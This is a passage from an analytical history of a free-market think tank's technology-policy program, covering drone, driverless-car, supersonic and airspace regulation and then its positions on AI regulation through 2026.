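| Any collision | 0.0000306 | 374,000 years of flight |
| Damage to the aircraft | 0.00000612 | 1.87 million years of flight |
| Injury or death on board | 0.0000000612 | 187 million years of flight |

Dourado and Hammond thought that drone operators would avoid airplanes better than birds do, because people can reason about where airplanes fly. They acknowledged that drones are made of harder materials, which might do more damage, and that their estimate would not cover swarms. Fortune (2016) also noted that there was no real data on what a drone would do to an airliner. With so few facts about drones themselves, estimates depended mostly on assumptions. McNabb (2016), in *Is Drone Risk Extreme or Minimal?*, pointed out that AeroKinetics, a Texas defense firm, had also started from bird strikes and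 reached the opposite conclusion.

Better evidence came in November 2017, when university researchers working for the FAA reported that drones do more structural damage than birds of the same weight at the same speed, because of their motors, batteries and other rigid parts. The study's estimate of how often collisions would happen was already in doubt. If a million drones each flew ten hours a year, they would hit an aircraft about once in 330 years at the study's rate. The first confirmed collision in the United States came in September 2017, eighteen months after publication, when a hobbyist flew a drone out of sight near New York and it struck an Army helicopter. In January 2025 another drone punched a hole in the wing of a plane fighting the Los Angeles fires.

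Both aircraft landed safely, so Dourado and Hammond may still be right that deaths will be very rare. But drones, unlike birds, have operators who fly them toward things they want to see, including fires and the aircraft fighting them. In their study, Dourado and Hammond treated human judgment only as a reason to expect fewer collisions.

Dourado cited the estimate before the Senate that March as proof that the proposed limits were too strict, and he called the registration rule illegal. A federal appeals court agreed with him on registration in May 2017, because Congress had barred the FAA from making new rules for model aircraft. Congress restored the registration requirement seven months later.

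The rule that matters most for drone delivery requires operators to keep the drone in sight. In 2015 Dourado and colleagues expected that the technology to fly beyond the operator's sight would probably be ready by the time the FAA finished its rules. They also warned that innovation would go abroad, and in 2016 the American company Zipline started its delivery service in Rwanda, carrying blood to hospitals. Since 2021 the FAA has allowed night flights and some flights over people without a waiver. In August 2025 it proposed Part 108, which would let companies with a permit or certificate routinely fly drones beyond the operator's sight. *Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026) said the proposal could transform emergency response, inspection and delivery if the FAA got the safety design right. *The Great Drone Debate* (Daleo, 2026) described how that promise clashed with safety fears.

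*FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026. The FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* describes full drone integration, which Congress had wanted by 2015, as work in progress. The eleven-year delay supports the program's complaint about slow regulators, but it doesn't prove that drones could have flown safely out of their operators' sight in 2016. The new rule would also still require companies to get permission.

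### Driverless cars

Thierer and Ryan Hagemann made the same case for cars in a 2014 Mercatus paper, "Removing Roadblocks to Intelligent Vehicles and Driverless Cars". Human error plays a part in most crashes, and crashes then killed more than 30,000 Americans a year, so they saw delaying the technology as a cause of more deaths. They expected courts to settle liability for accidents, with more of it moving from drivers to manufacturers. They opposed special rules in advance on privacy, hacking or the ethics of crashes. The argument is stronger for driverless cars than for most technologies because the lives saved can be counted.

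Arizona came close to trying their policy. In December 2016 Uber refused to get a California permit for its self-driving cars, lost their registrations and moved them to Arizona, which required no permit. In March 2018 one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The software had failed to identify her correctly, and the employee who was supposed to take over was looking at a phone. Uber settled with members of her family within two weeks. The threat of a lawsuit produced compensation, but the paper had relied on courts to develop the law case by case, and a private settlement creates no precedent.

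Waymo, Google's sister company, has since carried passengers without a driver in several cities, with far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, according to its published safety data. This supports what Thierer and Hagemann said about the benefits. But Waymo built much of this record in California, where it needed permits at each stage, so requiring permission did not prevent the innovation.

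As of 2026, states still decide whether a company may run driverless cars on their roads. Federal regulators set safety standards for the vehicles and have required crash reports since 2021. Texas, which had required no permit since 2017, passed a law in 2025 that makes companies get state authorization before they operate cars without a human driver.

### Supersonic flight and shared flights

Since 1973 the FAA has banned civilian aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land, because the sonic boom disturbs people below. In "Make America Boom Again", a 2016 Mercatus paper, Samuel Hammond and Dourado argued that because the ban limits speed rather than noise, manufacturers gain nothing by designing quieter supersonic planes. They wanted the FAA to replace it with a noise limit. This is the program's most persuasive proposal on transport and also one of the least permissionless,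 since manufacturers would have to show that a plane was quiet enough before it flew.

Boom, the company Dourado joined in 2017, flew a test jet faster than sound in January 2025 without an audible boom on the ground. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days and to adopt a final noise standard within two years. It is unclear how far the FAA had got with the repeal by December 2026. Boom and others had lobbied for the same change for years, and there is no evidence that the Mercatus paper prompted the order.

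Koopman took up a smaller cause, flight sharing. Private pilots may split the cost of a flight with their passengers, and around 2014 websites such as Flytenow began to help them find passengers. The FAA ruled that a pilot who advertises to the public is running an airline and needs an airline's license. A federal appeals court upheld that view in December 2015. Private pilots can still share costs with people they know but can't offer seats to the public. The FAA's argument is reasonable, because a stranger who books a seat online cannot easily judge an amateur pilot, while a friend may have some idea of the pilot's ability.

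### Who gets the airspace?

In 2013 Brito, Dourado and Thierer treated the sky as an open platform. Brent Skorup, who had earlier worked on radio spectrum, doubted that it could stay open once thousands of delivery drones and air taxis wanted the same routes. In "Auctioning Airspace", published as a Mercatus paper in 2018 and later as a law review article, he warned that regulators would probably give routes to the first companies to ask, as they had with takeoff slots at crowded airports, where the practice protected established airlines from newcomers. He proposed that the government divide low-altitude airspace into corridors and auction or lease exclusive use of them. He later suggested that states and cities lease the air above public roads, which would keep drones away from private land and raise some money.

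Skorup's plan fits Brito's old argument about spectrum better than it fits the 2013 comment. Someone has to control access to a scarce resource, and Skorup preferred owners and prices to officials. But a newcomer would have to buy a lease or deal with the company that held one, unlike someone starting a website. The plan also depends on who owns the airspace. In 1946 the Supreme Court held that landowners control the air immediately above their land, without saying how high that goes, and the FAA claims authority over aircraft down to the ground. Under Part 108 as the FAA proposed it, drone companies would share the airspace without auctions or exclusive routes, and would use approved data services to keep their flights apart.

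## Artificial intelligence

### A federal commission for robots

In 2014 the law professor Ryan Calo proposed a single federal body to advise on robots, including drones and driverless cars. His paper for the Brookings Institution, *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, begins with Toyota drivers who alleged that their cars had accelerated on their own. Road safety regulators found that floor mats could trap the pedal, but some experts suspected the software, and the government had to ask NASA engineers to check it. Calo concluded that officials lacked the expertise needed to deal with robots. His commission would advise every level of government but would not make rules, "at least not in any initial incarnation."

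Thierer argued against a federal robotics commission in *Problems with Precautionary Principle-Minded Tech Regulation & a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014). He wrote that agencies that begin as advisers rarely remain so. He also warned that robotics companies could capture the commission, as airlines had captured the Civil Aeronautics Board, which shielded them from competition until Congress abolished it. He argued that the commission would end up regulating computing, because robots are built from processors, sensors and networks. He preferred to leave accidents to product liability law, and asked whether America had needed a "Federal Steam Agency" to become a leader in steam power.

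In 1852, after steamboat boiler explosions had killed well over a thousand people, Congress set up a system of federal inspectors who tested boilers and licensed engineers. Congress acted after the harm, as Thierer would have wished, but lawsuits had not solved the problem, and the remedy was an agency for one technology. The Civil Aeronautics Board is better evidence for him, although it controlled fares and routes, which Calo's commission would not have done.

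In June 2016 the White House science office asked the public how the government should prepare for artificial intelligence. Thierer and Castillo (2016) responded for the program with the five-page *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. (Andrea Castillo, the program's manager and Brito's co-author on Bitcoin, later took the name O'Sullivan.) They argued that officials could not sensibly regulate AI until they had defined it, since voice recognition, fraud detection and medical diagnosis pose different risks. They accepted that some kinds of AI might deserve more attention from regulators if they seriously endangered the public, but did not say which kinds or what regulators should do.

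That October the White House reported a general consensus among commenters that broad regulation of AI would be inadvisable for now. The program held the same position.

### The 2017 paper

*Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell 2017) expanded the comment into the program's fullest statement on AI. Raymond Russell, an undergraduate, had come to Mercatus as a Google Policy Fellow. Google, which had a large stake in AI policy, paid the fellows' stipends and so helped, in a small way, to staff the program.

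The paper defined AI broadly, as any technology that appears to act like a rational being. "Weak" AI does one narrow job. Apple's assistant Siri, for example, could suggest a Chinese restaurant but could not trade gold. A stronger system might do well in several fields. Artificial general intelligence would be able to master many fields with some independence, and superintelligence would exceed the collective intelligence of humanity. The paper treated neither of these last two as inevitable, and predicted that most AI of the next few decades "will likely remain weak and highly specialized." Much of its advice depends on this forecast, because if each system does one job, officials can sort systems by risk and leave the harmless ones alone.

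Their main evidence was again the internet. In its 1997 framework for online commerce, the Clinton administration stated that the private sector should lead and governments should avoid undue restrictions. The European Union had adopted a directive in 1995 that restricted how companies collected and used personal data. By 2015, eleven of the twenty leading internet companies were American and none came from the EU.

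The other nine were in China, Japan and South Korea, which undermines the lesson. China made websites register with the state, censored them and blocked foreign rivals, yet produced several of the leaders. Thierer and colleagues also attributed much of Europe's lag to its attitude to failure. European companies also had to deal with many languages and national markets. Privacy law may have held them back, but this comparison cannot show by how much.

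The authors cited an estimate that AI would bring benefits of $1.49 trillion to $2.95 trillion over ten years. They also misreported a forecast for one healthcare AI market, writing that it would grow from $633.8 million in 2014 to more than $6.6 trillion in 2021, when the forecast was in billions. The figure they gave is about a third of the size of the American economy.

Thierer and colleagues treated bias more carefully. Latanya Sweeney of Harvard had found that searches for names common among black Americans brought up advertisements hinting at a criminal record. Some scholars wanted regulators to inspect the algorithms behind such results. Thierer's group replied that inspectors would learn little from the code of a self-learning program, and that a regulator examining trade secrets in private would be a second opaque authority. They argued that companies already had a reason to fix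 errors, because competitors would exploit them, and that existing discrimination law might cover much of the rest. But they thought more public oversight might be appropriate for police and courts.

The point about code is fair, but an auditor can test what a system does without knowing how it works, which is how Sweeney found the advertisements. The profit motive also works best when the person harmed is a customer. When an employer's software rejects good applicants, the employer and the applicants may never find out. To show that algorithms compare well with people, the paper quoted the law professor Anupam Chander, who thought a consciously racist algorithm was less likely than a racist human decision-maker. Chander's article as a whole was less reassuring. He warned that algorithms would learn discrimination from the world's data, and he wanted their designers to correct for it.

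They responded to a well-known Oxford study, which had put 47 percent of American jobs at high risk of automation, by pointing out that farming had once employed most Americans and now employed less than 3 percent, without leaving the rest out of work. They also cited a finding that companies making heavy use of industrial robots had added 1.25 million jobs in six years. This finding is weak evidence about the whole economy, because growing companies are the ones that buy robots, and the count leaves out jobs lost at their competitors.

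The paper acknowledged that wages could stagnate and that the benefits might take decades to reach ordinary workers. It discussed aid for people displaced by automation, a larger tax credit for low earners and even a basic income, which is a lot of public spending for a free-market center to consider. Its optimistic forecast depends on people keeping an advantage over machines in some kinds of work, which was easier to assume when each machine did one job.

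On safety, they used an estimate that Thierer and Caleb Watney had made for the program in 2016. If regulation slowed the arrival of driverless cars by 5 percent, there would be 15,500 more road deaths over 31 years. A 25 percent delay would lead to 112,400 more over 40 years. The estimate depends on the cars being much safer than human drivers, which regulators could not yet know.

The paper gave much less space to advanced AI. It conceded that some experts had made doomsday predictions "more tethered in reality" than the films, and cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in a footnote, but did not answer his argument. Elsewhere it reminded policymakers that life is not a science fiction movie.

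Their recommendations included a ten-point checklist from an earlier Mercatus paper. Under the checklist, policymakers should rely on existing law and the courts, but also keep and expand immunities like Section 230. Thierer's history of the internet contains the same tension. In the title of a 2023 article, Thierer, by then at R Street, and a co-author predicted that AI systems that generate text and images would be "decimated" without such immunity.

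### Soft law

Thierer and colleagues recommended soft law rather than new regulation. Soft law consists of codes of conduct, technical standards and official guidance that influence companies without legally binding them. One of their examples was a 2014 international safety standard for personal care robots. To coordinate such efforts, they favored a proposal by the scholars Gary Marchant and Wendell Wallach for committees that would monitor a technology, bring interested parties together and suggest solutions, but have no power to regulate. These committees would closely resemble the advisory body that Calo had proposed and Thierer had attacked three years earlier.

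They saw some of the danger, acknowledging that an industry might capture informal committees more easily without anyone noticing. Soft law could also become "a kind of soft tyranny," in which agencies threaten companies into concessions that no statute requires. Brito had criticized such threats in a law journal in 2014.

Thierer, Ryan Hagemann and Jennifer Huddleston Skees, a Mercatus colleague, took up the subject in "Soft Law for Hard Problems", a 2018 law journal article. They started from what they called the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than legislatures and agencies can write binding rules. They argued that American agencies had already turned to soft law for most new technologies, for better or worse, and would do so more often.

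In *Evasive Entrepreneurs and the Future of Governance* (Cato Institute, 2020), Thierer defended innovators who work around outdated rules and so pressure governments to change them. The book's chapter on soft law is subtitled "The Reconciliation of Permissionless & Responsible Innovation", according to Thierer's list of his writings. Supporters of responsible innovation want developers to consider a product's ethical and social effects while designing it.

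The same year, he filed a Mercatus comment praising draft White House guidance on AI, under which agencies would consider options such as voluntary standards and pilot programs before regulating. The final version required agencies to publish plans, but in 2022 Stanford researchers found that most had not.

Soft law mostly completes Thierer's original position. His 2014 essay already recommended self-regulation, social norms and public pressure, and he never changed his view of who should bear the burden of proof for binding rules. But he now accepted that officials should bring companies and critics together and publish guidance before anyone had been hurt. A developer who has to follow a code to satisfy insurers, customers or an agency is, to some extent, asking permission.

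In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Calo (2017) doubted that such codes would hold. He expected the few companies dominating AI to prefer ethical standards to binding rules because they could drop a standard without any tangible penalty. He also argued that law need not always lag behind technology. In his view, the Federal Trade Commission had kept up because its ban on unfair and deceptive practices applies to any technology. But he thought government lacked expertise, which left officials to take companies at their word or do nothing.

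Thierer answers that hard law backs up soft law, since injured people can sue and regulators can recall products. In 2023 he published an essay titled "The Many Ways Government Already Regulates Artificial Intelligence". Calo's example of the FTC lends some support to his argument.

But in the meantime, as driverless cars show, a voluntary system can miss the companies that most need it. From 2017, federal guidance invited companies to publish assessments of their own safety. Uber had not published one when its car killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018, and federal crash investigators later recommended making the assessments compulsory.

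### Harm that cannot be undone

Fixing problems afterwards works for a faulty car, which the manufacturer can recall, but not for an AI model that thousands of people have copied, or a virus designed with its help. Three weeks before the Mercatus paper, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark (2017), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, observed that governments typically regulate industries such as food, drugs and airlines after something bad has happened. Many people preferred not to wait for mistakes with AI, because it was moving so fast and might have such large effects.

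Thierer and colleagues addressed this in a footnote that repeated, almost unchanged, the five conditions for precaution from Thierer's 2016 book. An AI disaster could easily meet two of them by being irreversible and catastrophic. But by the time anyone can prove that the disaster is also highly probable and immediate, it may be too late to prevent it.

The paper was less strict about evidence when it counted the harm from delay. Its figure of 15,500 road deaths is a statistical projection. By the same arithmetic, a 1 percent chance of a disaster that kills two million people amounts to 20,000 expected deaths. Nobody knows the real probability of such a disaster, but an analysis that counts projected road deaths should try to count expected deaths from disasters too.

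Thierer makes the good point that such calculations can justify stopping anything, because anyone can imagine a remote disaster and make it as large as the argument requires. In his 2014 essay he warned that a society that plans only for worst cases never gets the best ones. In a 2023 R Street study of existential risk he added that worldwide controls on AI would be unworkable, and that the power needed to enforce them would itself be dangerous. These arguments are persuasive against a global ban but much less so against testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, which may delay a developer by some weeks and needs no worldwide controls.

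Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued for rules of that kind in "Frontier AI Regulation", a 2023 paper on the most capable models. They gave three reasons why waiting might fail. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and copies can spread beyond anyone's control. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and possibly licenses. Licenses would be hard for small companies to get and could protect the largest ones, which is the capture Thierer had warned about in 2014. Testing and reporting carry less of that risk and seem the better place to start.

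### The forecast of narrow AI

The 2017 prediction that AI would stay specialized was common. Calo, Thierer's best-known critic in those years, shared it and largely agreed with him on advanced AI. Calo saw nothing in research at the time that pointed toward machines with even the full intelligence of a lower mammal, and he thought that fear of an AI apocalypse drew attention away from harms already happening.

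Both predictions proved wrong less than ten years into the authors' "next few decades". In late 2026, one general-purpose model can write software, translate a contract, prove a new theorem and suggest a Chinese restaurant. The word "most" makes the predictions partly defensible, since spam filters and fraud detectors are still everywhere, but general-purpose systems, which the authors did not expect, now dominate the policy debate.

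This matters because their advice was to sort AI by application. So was that of Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, and who debated the program's authors in Communications of the ACM's *Point/Counterpoint on AI Regulation* (2018). Etzioni wanted governments to leave research alone and regulate uses. In Communications of the ACM's *Should AI Technology Be Regulated?* he proposed five rules:

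- Nobody should turn AI into a weapon.
- The people who build, own or operate an AI should answer for what it does.
- An AI should disclose that it is not human.
- It should not keep or reveal confidential information without approval from the source.
- It should not increase existing bias.

O'Sullivan and Thierer replied in *Regulators Should Allow the Greatest Space for AI Innovation* that permissionless innovation should be the governing policy. The two sides were closer than their headlines suggested, since Etzioni also opposed a new AI agency, relied on existing liability law and feared hasty rules. They disagreed about whether to write new rules on matters such as privacy and bias before seeing what existing rules could do.

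A general-purpose model is awkward for both of them because it has no single application. The same model may help one person study chemistry and another make poison, and neither a medical regulator nor a transport regulator is responsible for all of it. Officials can still punish fraud or bad medical advice when they find it, but the model has the dangerous ability before anyone chooses a use for it.

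Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, count Thierer among those who would leave AI largely to the market, supported by existing law and soft law. They expect AI to be unusually hard to regulate well, partly because forecasts are so poor. For over a decade, forecasters kept predicting that solar power's growth would level off, while the industry grew by roughly 25 percent a year. Thierer and colleagues took the same uncertainty as a reason for patience, but if nobody can forecast AI, there may not be time to correct its mistakes.

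### After 2022

Thierer did his later work on AI at the R Street Institute, not in the program, but the ideas are recognizably the same. In March 2024 he told a House subcommittee that the country needed a national AI framework based on its internet policy of the 1990s. That May he proposed a "learning period moratorium", a pause on new AI regulation. The phrase recalls a 2004 law that kept the FAA from writing most passenger safety rules for commercial spaceflight while the industry gained experience.

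A pause goes further than the program's old default, which allowed a restriction at any time if there was a compelling case for it. It would also take power from the states. In 2014 Thierer had objected to a federal robotics commission because "a single point of action is also a single point of failure." He now worried that dozens of different state laws would burden products sold nationwide. A press article, reposted by the R Street Institute as *The high price of regulating AI*, describes the state laws as a rejection of his approach that imposes broad compliance duties instead of targeting specific abuses.

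In April 2025 Thierer submitted his proposed moratorium to a House inquiry on data privacy. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Many people had lobbied for such a ban, so it is hard to say how much his proposal contributed. The Senate removed the ban from the bill in July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters failed to get a similar measure into the annual defense bill that December, and President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the debate in Congress continued into 2026. California's law on the largest AI models has been in force since January 2026.

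Mercatus has kept publishing on AI without Thierer. Matthew Mittelsteadt wrote an introduction to AI for policymakers in 2023. Dean Ball, a research fellow there in 2024 and early 2025, opposed California's first attempt to regulate the largest models and joined Thierer and a third author in criticizing state AI laws.

But in October 2024 Ball wrote an article for TIME with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is far more worried about advanced AI than he is. They proposed that leading developers disclose important new capabilities, publish their arguments that a model is safe and protect employees who report dangers. These light duties would apply before any harm occurred, and would give outsiders some of the evidence that critics must produce under Thierer's approach. Ball left for the White House in April 2025 and helped to write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.
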